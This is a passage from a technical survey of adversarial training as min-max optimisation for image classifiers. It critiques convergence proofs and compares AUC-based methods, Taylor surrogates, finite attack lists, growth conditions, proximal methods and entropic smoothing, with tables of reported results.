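The limit of 7/6 comes from a loose step in the proof's bound on the squared distance between α and its best value. One ascent step multiplies this distance by at most 1 − 1/κ. The proof then uses the inequality ‖u + v‖² ≤ 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖² twice, which multiplies the factor by four. The resulting bound gives the intended rate only if 4(1 − 1/κ) < 1 − 1/(2κ), which requires κ < 7/6.

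The proof fails even below that limit. It also splits a squared distance using an adjustable constant ε₀ > 0, which multiplies one of the terms by 1 + ε₀. The next displayed inequality replaces this factor with κ/32, which is valid only if κ > 32, since 1 + ε₀ > 1.

The condition κ ≤ 7/6 also can never be met. The only curvature of g in α comes from −p(1 − p)α², so μ is at most 2p(1 − p). For a positive example, the derivative of g in a changes at the rate 2(1 − p), so L is at least 2(1 − p) and κ is at least 1/p. With one positive in ten examples, κ is at least 10. The same argument for a negative example gives κ ≥ 1/(1 − p), and the two bounds together imply that κ is at least 2 for every p. A stronger penalty cannot help, because it adds concavity in δ but not in α.

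The bound also contains a term of about 1.5κ⁴L²Δ, where Δ bounds the squared distance between two perturbed versions of the same image. Longer training, larger batches and a more exact inner search do not change it. Hou and colleagues call this term small, but for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, Δ is about 12, so the term would be about 18 even if κ and L were both 1.

### Experiments on long-tailed images

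Hou and colleagues trained WideResNet-28 networks on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. In CIFAR-10-LT, class sizes fall exponentially until the smallest class has 1% as many images as the largest. The first five classes are merged into the negative class and the last five into the positive class, which gives about one positive for every nine negatives. The other two datasets have the same ratio.

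The table gives the test AUC on clean images and under AutoAttack. "Scheduled PGD" is PGD with the falling target for the stationary condition.

| Loss | Training attack | CIFAR-10-LT, clean | CIFAR-10-LT, attacked | CIFAR-100-LT, clean | CIFAR-100-LT, attacked | MNIST-LT, clean | MNIST-LT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.726 | 0.008 | 0.638 | 0.012 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
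| Cross-entropy | PGD | 0.666 | 0.268 | 0.619 | 0.270 | 0.949 | 0.862 |
| Cross-entropy | scheduled PGD | 0.683 | 0.438 | 0.620 | 0.271 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
| AUC | none | 0.789 | 0.074 | 0.646 | 0.131 | 0.990 | 0.403 |
| AUC | PGD | 0.735 | 0.436 | 0.630 | 0.310 | 0.977 | 0.938 |
| AUC | scheduled PGD | 0.753 | 0.529 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.985 | 0.931 |

With the same type of training attack, the AUC loss outperforms cross-entropy in every column. On CIFAR-10-LT with scheduled PGD, it raises AUC under AutoAttack from 0.438 to 0.529 and clean AUC from 0.683 to 0.753. The schedule matters about as much as the loss on this dataset. Adding the schedule to plain PGD raises AUC under attack by 0.170 with cross-entropy and by 0.093 with the AUC loss. On CIFAR-100-LT, the schedule helps only with the AUC loss, and on MNIST-LT it slightly lowers AUC under attack with that loss.

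These comparisons give no evidence about the penalty, because Hou and colleagues do not compare values of γ, and the networks might well have trained successfully without one. The gains more likely come from the schedule and from the AUC loss in the outer minimisation, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. AUC training also improves clean AUC on all three datasets when there is no training attack, so part of the advantage is unrelated to robustness.

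An attacked AUC of 0.529 is also low, since a model that assigns random scores has an AUC of about 0.5 with or without an attack. On CIFAR-100-LT, even the best network falls below 0.5 under attack.

AutoAttack may also overstate the AUC under attack, because it searches for misclassified images rather than the worst ranking. The CIFAR-10-LT network trained with the AUC loss and no attack has an AUC of 0.074 under AutoAttack but only 0.006 under 20-step PGD. The choice of attack makes little difference for the two networks trained with scheduled PGD. Their lowest AUCs across the attacks tested are 0.528 with the AUC loss and 0.431 with cross-entropy.

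### Successors to AdAUC

Yang and colleagues keep the AUC loss but allow standard attacks on single examples. This removes the original reason for the penalty, and their abstract does not mention a penalty. They also prove a generalisation bound and speed up training with a variance-reduced gradient method, which reduces the noise from small batches. They report experiments on five long-tailed datasets.

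*DRAUC* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps a quadratic penalty but uses it as WRM does, to relax a Wasserstein limit on how far the data distribution may move. This limit is a budget shared by all the examples, which couples them again because the best use of the budget depends on all of them. Training alternates between the same four operations, but maximises over distributions instead of separate perturbations.

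Dai and colleagues replace the objective with an upper bound, rather than making the problem concave so that the minimum and maximum can be exchanged exactly. Moving a minimum in front of a maximum never lowers the value, so training on the exchanged problem still controls the original one. They make this exchange once for a and b and once for the penalty strength, which the Wasserstein limit introduces as a variable to minimise over. Neither exchange requires weak concavity, but the bound may be loose.

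Dai and colleagues centre their penalty on the clean example and adjust its strength during training. The strength rises when the perturbations exceed the allowed budget and falls when they use less. Nothing keeps the strength above ρ, so the inner search isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. A small learning rate for the strength keeps the penalty high for longer, so early training uses only weak perturbations. The smallest rate they tried worked best when only 1% of the examples were positive.

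Dai and colleagues also found that a shared budget makes the rare class easy to attack. Suppose that one positive has a score of 0.99 and 99 negatives have a score of 0.01, and that the adversary can move the scores directly. Moving all of them to 0.0198 destroys the ranking at an average squared distance of only 0.0095. (The paper gives 0.0097, which leaves out a square that is in its own formula.) The positive accounts for 99% of that distance. The model would then train on a "positive" example that looks like a negative one. Dai and colleagues therefore give each class its own budget and penalty strength.

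Dai and colleagues tested the method on images with common corruptions, not on adversarial attacks. With 10% positives, a ResNet-32 trained with separate budgets reached an AUC of 86.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.7% for a shared budget, 83.1% for cross-entropy and 81.9% for AUC training without perturbations. On clean images its AUC was 91.0%, slightly below the 91.5% of AUC training without perturbations. The benefit of separate budgets is less clear than that of the method as a whole, because they did better than a shared budget in six of eight comparisons on corrupted CIFAR-10 but in only three of six on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet.

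*Doubly Robust AUC Optimization against Noisy and Adversarial Samples* (Zhang et al., 2023) also uses an upper bound, here on the adversarial AUC risk. It combines adversarial training with self-paced learning, which introduces easy examples before hard ones, to protect the model against both noisy data and attacks.

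## Methods that do not need a strongly concave surrogate

In ranking, the structure of the pair loss made a penalty on δ unnecessary. Other methods avoid the penalty for more general losses, so they do not need the condition γ > ρ, which keeps perturbations shorter than G/ρ. They instead require assumptions about the size of the allowed set, the quality of the attacks or the shape of the loss.

### Taylor surrogates on a small set

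A Taylor polynomial in δ approximates the loss well throughout the allowed set if that set is small enough. In *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021) replace the loss with its Taylor polynomial of order k around a fixed point. In adversarial training, the natural choice of point would be the clean input. Let f(δ) again be the loss at fixed θ, with gradient g and Hessian H at δ = 0.

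- With k = 0, the surrogate is the clean loss f(0), and the method is ordinary training.
- With k = 1, the surrogate is f(0) + ⟨g, δ⟩. Its maximum is f(0) + ε‖g‖ under a Euclidean limit and f(0) + ε‖g‖₁ under an ℓ∞ limit, where FGSM finds it in one step.
- With k = 2, the surrogate gains the term ½δᵀHδ. The resulting quadratic need not be concave, but an algorithm that only multiplies H by vectors can still approximate its global maximum over a Euclidean ball.

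From k = 3 onwards, even maximising the polynomial is NP-hard in general.

The earlier loss 2aδ + b + δ², with δ between −1 and 1, shows the effect of the order k. Its true maximum is 2|a| + b + 1. For k = 0, the surrogate is b, so training never changes a. For k = 1, the surrogate's maximum is 2|a| + b. This is 1 below the true maximum for every a and b, so its gradient in θ is correct. For k = 2, the surrogate is exact.

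Because the worst-case loss can have kinks, Ostrovskii and colleagues measure progress by the gradient of its Moreau envelope in θ. If that gradient has length at most τ, the worst-case loss has a subgradient no longer than τ at some nearby θ. Their main theorem assumes that θ meets the tolerance τ/6 for the surrogate problem. It then meets the tolerance τ for the original problem if the Euclidean diameter D of the allowed set is small enough. For small τ, and up to a factor that depends on k, the condition is

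D ≤ max{ τ/L_θz , (τ²/(L_θθ Rₖ))^(1/(k+1)) }

Here L_θθ and L_θz are the constants from the smoothness lemma of Sinha and colleagues, and Rₖ bounds how fast the k-th derivative in δ changes, so R₁ = L.

A Euclidean limit of 0.1 gives D = 0.2, and the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel gives D of about 3.5. The table shows the smallest τ that the theorem's explicit constants allow for these two sets when every smoothness constant equals 1, the parameter gradient has norm at most 1, and the higher mixed derivatives vanish.

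| Order k | Largest D, for small τ | Smallest τ at D = 0.2 | Smallest τ at D = 3.5 | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | proportional to τ | 1.5 | 6.3 | order 1/τ² |
| 1 | proportional to τ | 0.48 | 8.3 | order 1/τ² |
| 2 | proportional to τ^(2/3) | 0.12 | 9.0 | order 1/τ^(13/3) |

No gradient here is longer than 1, so a tolerance of 1 or more guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore uninformative at 8/255 for every order in the table. At D = 0.2 it is informative for k = 1 and k = 2, but the algorithm for k = 1 has a stricter condition that raises its smallest τ to 40. Only the quadratic surrogate (k = 2) still has an informative guarantee, and halving τ multiplies its bound on computation by about 20. The guarantee is likely to be worse for real networks, because their derivatives can change much faster than this example assumes, and for ReLU networks the constants are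 infinite.

A sharper proof could improve the constants but not the way D scales with τ. Ostrovskii and colleagues construct losses for which the surrogate has an exact stationary point that is far from stationary for the original problem, at diameters only a constant factor above their condition. (For k = 0, their example expands the loss around a point away from the middle of the set, whereas the clean input lies in the middle.)

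The algorithm for k = 1 is close to existing practice. When L_θz is small, it maximises the linear model exactly and then updates θ with the true gradient at that perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this is FGSM training, so the theorem describes a regime in which one-step adversarial training provably works. The FGSM-trained network in Cevher's comparison collapsed, as one would expect once a linear model no longer describes the loss over the allowed set. When L_θz is large, the algorithm subtracts (L/2)‖δ‖² from the linear model. Maximising the result amounts to one projected gradient step of size 1/L from the clean input. A linear model is already concave, so the penalty only smooths the outer problem.

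### A finite list of attacks

Another option is to restrict the adversary to K candidate perturbations δ₁, …, δ_K for each input, produced by K different attacks. Razaviyayn and colleagues describe this construction in their survey. The worst candidate is also the best choice of weights:

maxₖ ℓ(θ; x₀ + δₖ, y) = max over w of Σₖ wₖ ℓ(θ; x₀ + δₖ, y)

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one. The right-hand side is linear in w, so the inner problem is concave whatever the network looks like, and methods for nonconvex–concave problems apply.

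One can still add a quadratic penalty, but on the weights, where it has no threshold to clear. Subtracting (c/2)‖w‖² makes the inner problem strongly concave for any c > 0 and lowers the maximum by at most c/2. In the two-parameter example with candidates 1 and −1, the penalised maximum is

b + 1 + 4a²/c − c/4 for |a| ≤ c/4

At a = 0 the two weights are equal and the gradient is (0, 1), which is the direction DDi finds. The error disappears as c shrinks, whereas the error from a penalty on δ remains.

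This works because the list contains the true maximisers. In the earlier example with 784 independent pixels, random restarts fall far short of the true maximum, so a list of the points they find would give a concave problem with the wrong answer. The convergence theory also requires each candidate's loss to vary smoothly with θ. If the attacks are rerun after every update and take sign steps, a tiny change in θ can flip a sign and make a candidate jump.

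The survey reports the following test accuracies (%) on MNIST, comparing the method with two earlier defences. They are mainly of historical interest.

| Attack | ε | Defence A | Defence B | Finite list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.58 | 97.21 | 98.20 |
| FGSM | 0.2 | 96.09 | 96.19 | 97.04 |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 94.82 | 96.17 | 96.66 |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 89.84 | 96.14 | 96.23 |
| PGD | 0.2 | 94.64 | 95.01 | 96.00 |
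| PGD | 0.3 | 91.41 | 94.36 | 95.17 |
| PGD | 0.4 | 78.67 | 94.11 | 94.22 |

The finite list does best under every attack, though its lead over defence B is only 0.11 points under the largest PGD attack. FGSM and PGD are the kind of attack such a list might contain, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would do against attacks that search differently.

### Growth conditions

Concavity guarantees that gradient ascent cannot stop at a poor perturbation, but weaker conditions can guarantee this too. Write Δ(δ) = m(θ) − ℓ(θ, δ) for the amount by which a perturbation falls short of the worst case. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every δ,

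‖∇δ ℓ(θ, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ Δ(δ)

The slope can then vanish only at a global maximum. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition is more general:

‖∇δ ℓ(θ, δ)‖ ≥ C Δ(δ)ᵖ

with C > 0 and an exponent p between 1/2 and 1. At p = 1/2 it is the PL condition. A larger p allows a flatter top, so −t² satisfies the inequality with p = 1/2 and −t⁴ with p = 3/4. Under a size limit, the gradient on the left is replaced by the part of it that the limit does not block.

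Every μ-strongly concave function satisfies the PL condition, but so do some functions that are not concave. For example, −t² − 3 sin² t satisfies it, although its second derivative rises to 4 and a quadratic penalty would need γ > 4 to make it strongly concave. Its only stationary point is the maximum at t = 0, and gradient ascent with small steps converges to it from any starting point. If the PL condition holds for every θ with the same μ, gradient methods have the same order of complexity as in the strongly concave case.

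A global condition of this kind is implausible for adversarial losses, because it rules out any local maximum below the global one. It fails even for the quadratic δ² + 2aδ + b on [−1, 1] when 0 < a < 1, because ascent can stop at δ = −1, where the loss is 4a below its maximum.

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka–Lojasiewicz condition*, require the KL inequality only for perturbations that are already nearly optimal. Let s be the length of the shortest subgradient of the outer objective at θ. The inequality has to hold where

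0 < Δ(δ) ≤ r sᵠ

for some constants r > 0 and φ > 0. As training approaches a stationary θ, s goes to zero, so the region may shrink. They illustrate this with θ between 1 and 2, δ between −1 and 1, and the inner objective

θ(1 − δ²)³ − (1 − δ²)²

The function's maximum is θ − 1, at δ = 0. At δ = 1 and δ = −1 the slope is zero and the value is 0, so ascent can get stuck there, θ − 1 below the maximum. With the added outer terms, s is also θ − 1. The KL inequality holds with C = 1/2 and p = 1/2 for perturbations within (θ − 1)/2 of the maximum, but not on any region of fixed size.

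Their algorithm has to start with a nearly optimal perturbation. It then takes a gradient step on θ, short enough that the old perturbation stays inside the region, and runs ascent from there to get the next one. In adversarial training, this would mean storing a perturbation for every example. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of gradient evaluations grows like 1/τ^q, where

q = ((2p² − 2p + 1)/(1 − p)) × max{ 1/(1 − p), φ/p }

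With φ = 1, this gives q = 2 for p = 1/2 but q = 10 for p = 3/4. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 4 in the first case and about 1,000 in the second, where the maximum is flatter.

The local condition is weaker than the global one, but Lu and Wang prove that it still makes the worst-case loss differentiable at every interior θ that is not stationary. In the two-parameter example, the kink at a = 0 is not a stationary point, so the condition must fail. For small positive a, the poor local maximum at δ = −1 is only 4a below the global maximum, while s stays at √5, so no fixed r excludes it. The kinks that appear in training when a best perturbation switches peaks all bend upwards, so averaging over examples cannot cancel them. The condition therefore requires every such switch to happen at a stationary point, which seems unlikely for a dataset of thousands of images.

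The experiments use synthetic problems, not neural networks. In one, each inner problem splits into separate one-variable problems, so a global solver can check the answer. With 100 variables on each side, the average final worst-case loss over ten random instances was −224.55, and the perturbations found by the algorithm gave −224.87, so the inner search came very close to the true maximum. The algorithm needs the constants C, r and φ as inputs, but they are usually unknown, so this test used values chosen by trial.

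A further paper by Lu and Wang (2025), *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, covers allowed sets given by smooth inequalities c(δ) ≤ 0, onto which projection may be difficult. They introduce a second variable z and replace each inequality by

c(z) + ⟨∇c(z), δ − z⟩ + (L_c/2)‖δ − z‖² ≤ 0

where L_c is the smoothness constant of c. The left-hand side is never below c(δ) and equals it when z = δ, so the maximum is unchanged. With z fixed at the current perturbation, the inequality describes a Euclidean ball, and each inner step solves a convex problem over an intersection of balls. The exponent q stays the same. The method needs the local KL condition for the enlarged problem, and also a constraint qualification: from every allowed point, some direction must lead strictly inside all the constraints that are tight there. For ordinary ℓ∞ and Euclidean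 limits, projection is easy and this extension adds nothing.

Lu and Wang also explain when the local condition is plausible. For a fixed θ, any inner objective built from polynomial pieces satisfies a KL inequality near its maximum, but the constants may depend on θ. The difficulty is finding constants that work for every θ.

### A quadratic centred on the current perturbation

Proximal methods keep the quadratic but move its centre. From the current parameters θₜ and perturbation δₜ, each step solves

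min over θ of max over δ of ℓ(θ, δ) + (η/2)‖θ − θₜ‖² − (η/2)‖δ − δₜ‖²

and takes the solution as the next pair. If the loss is ρ-weakly concave in δ and ρ-weakly convex in θ, any η > ρ makes this subproblem strongly concave in δ and strongly convex in θ.

A penalty centred on the clean input pulls δ towards zero, so at the maximiser δ* of the penalised loss, the original loss still has slope γδ*. The proximal quadratic pulls δ towards δₜ instead. Once the iterates settle, δ = δₜ and the pull is zero, so the original loss has zero slope there and the bias is gone. *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) likewise proves that the saddle envelope, which is the value of the subproblem as a function of the centre (θₜ, δₜ), has exactly the same stationary points as the original loss.

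With θ fixed, suppose the inner objective is 2aδ + b + δ², where a = 0.25 and δ lies between −1 and 1. With η = 3, each proximal step replaces δ by 0.5 + 3δ and clips the result to the interval. Starting from 0, the perturbation moves to 0.5 and then to 1, the true worst case. If the penalty is instead centred on the clean input, with γ = 3, the penalised objective has its maximum at 0.5. But a proximal search that starts at −0.5 moves to −1 and stays there, at a local maximum whose value is 1 below the global one. Moving the centre therefore removes the bias caused by the fixed penalty, but the search may reach only a local maximum, whereas the fixed centre gives the global maximum of the biased problem.

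When θ moves too, the limit can be worse than a local maximum. For the earlier loss (θ − δ)², every pair with θ = δ is stationary, including θ = δ = 1, although the worst-case loss at θ = 1 is four times its minimum. For this reason, Razaviyayn and colleagues object that such methods ignore the order of minimisation and maximisation, which matters in defending against attacks.

The existing guarantees also need more than weak convexity and concavity. Liu, Rafique and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems*, assume that the problem has a Minty solution. This is a pair z* = (θ*, δ*) such that, from every other pair, a small step of descent in θ and ascent in δ never points away from z*:

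⟨∇θ ℓ(z), θ − θ*⟩ − ⟨∇δ ℓ(z), δ − δ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed z = (θ, δ)

If the loss has Lipschitz gradients, their method finds a nearly stationary pair in about 1/τ² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. With stochastic subgradients, the bound is of order 1/τ⁶.

A Minty solution may not exist even when the inner problem is strongly concave. Razaviyayn and colleagues give the example θ³ + 2θδ − δ², with both variables between −1 and 1, and show that neither of the stationary points (0, 0) and (−1, −1) is a Minty solution. They overlook a third stationary point, at θ = δ = −2/3, but it is not a Minty solution either. WRM's penalty would cover this example, since its guarantee does not depend on a Minty solution.

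Grimmer and colleagues replace the Minty assumption by a condition on how strongly θ and δ interact. The simplest case is

ℓ(θ, δ) = −(ρ/2)θ² + Aθδ + (ρ/2)δ²

for single numbers θ and δ, which has the wrong curvature in both variables. Solving the proximal problem over δ adds A²/(η − ρ) to the curvature in θ, for a total of −ρ + A²/(η − ρ). If A² > ρ(η − ρ), this is positive, and by symmetry the saddle envelope is convex in θ and concave in δ. Damped proximal steps, which move only part of the way to each solution, then converge to (0, 0) from any starting point. At η = 2ρ they need A > ρ, while full steps need A > 1.73ρ.

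For general losses, Grimmer and colleagues find three regimes. With strong interaction, the method converges to a stationary pair at a linear rate from any starting point. With weak interaction, it converges to a nearby stationary pair, but only from a good starting point. With moderate interaction, it may cycle or diverge.

Even the strong regime can be misleading for adversarial training. In the example, the limit is θ = 0 and δ = 0. At θ = 0 the loss is (ρ/2)δ², so the adversary ends at the perturbation that raises the loss least. Grimmer and colleagues acknowledge that problems in which one side moves first may need a different measure of success.

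The condition is also implausible for neural networks. *On the Linear Convergence of Extra-Gradient Methods for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2022) proves that a loss with strictly positive interaction dominance in both variables has exactly one stationary point. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, changes θ but not the function the network computes. Any stationary pair therefore has a copy at a different θ, unless all the units in each layer have identical weights.

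### Entropic smoothing

The adversary can also choose a probability distribution Q over the allowed perturbations instead of a single one, and pay for concentrating it. Let U be the uniform distribution on the allowed set. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the price and κ > 0 as its strength, the inner problem has an exact solution:

max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(θ, δ)] − κ KL(Q‖U) } = κ log E_U[exp(ℓ(θ, δ)/κ)]

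The average loss is linear in Q and the divergence is convex, so the problem is concave for every network and every κ. The right-hand side is a soft maximum that never exceeds the true maximum and approaches it as κ goes to zero.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, develop this idea with φ-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They add the divergence to the robust risk under the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Bounding this distance limits how far each example can move, rather than the average move, so the bound corresponds to the usual size limit ε.

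In the two-parameter example at a = 0, the true maximum is 1 above b. The soft maximum is 0.38 above b at κ = 1, 0.71 at κ = 0.1 and 0.95 at κ = 0.01. The soft maximum's gradient in θ is (0, 1), because Q puts equal weight on both sides. WRM penalises its adversary for distance from the clean input, whereas the entropic method penalises it for concentrating Q and imposes no threshold. A smaller κ gives a closer approximation but allows greater curvature in a, up to 4/κ.

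Wang and colleagues show that their regularised risk behaves like familiar penalties in different regimes. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a large κ, the soft maximum is approximately the average loss over U plus its variance divided by 2κ. Under a Euclidean limit, when κ is very small and ε is small, it is approximately f(0) + ε‖g‖, which penalises the gradient norm. Between these regimes, the penalty is a smoothed version of the gradient norm.

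The formula replaces a search with an average, but estimating that average can be just as hard. For a nearly linear loss on CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited in Euclidean norm, the best of a thousand uniform samples would typically achieve about 6% of the increase in loss from a single gradient step. Samplers that follow the gradient do better, but they can miss a distant peak, as PGD can. Wang and colleagues report a notable computational improvement over the unregularised problem and state-of-the-art results against various attacks in supervised learning, reinforcement learning and contextual learning. Concavity in Q alone would not explain these results, because a sampler still has to find the high-loss perturbations.

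### Assumptions and guarantees compared

In the table, τ is the tolerance on the gradient and D the Euclidean diameter of the allowed set.

| Method | Main assumption | Perturbations covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Taylor surrogate | Lipschitz first derivatives | D of order τ | θ nearly stationary for the true worst-case loss |
| Quadratic Taylor surrogate | Lipschitz second derivatives, Euclidean ball | D of order τ^(2/3) | θ nearly stationary for the true worst-case loss |
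| Finite list of attacks | the list contains a near-worst perturbation | any size | θ nearly stationary for the worst attack on the list |
| Global PL condition | ascent never stops below the maximum | any size | θ nearly stationary for the true worst-case loss |
| Local KL condition (Lu and Wang) | nearly optimal start, and no kinks except at stationary θ | any size | θ close to a nearly stationary point of the true worst-case loss |
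| Proximal steps (Liu and colleagues) | a Minty solution exists | any size | nearly stationary pair, perhaps with a weak perturbation |
| Proximal steps (Grimmer and colleagues) | strong interaction between θ and δ | no size limit imposed | stationary pair, perhaps with a weak perturbation |
| Entropic smoothing | accurate sampling of perturbations | any size | soft maximum that approaches the true one as κ shrinks |
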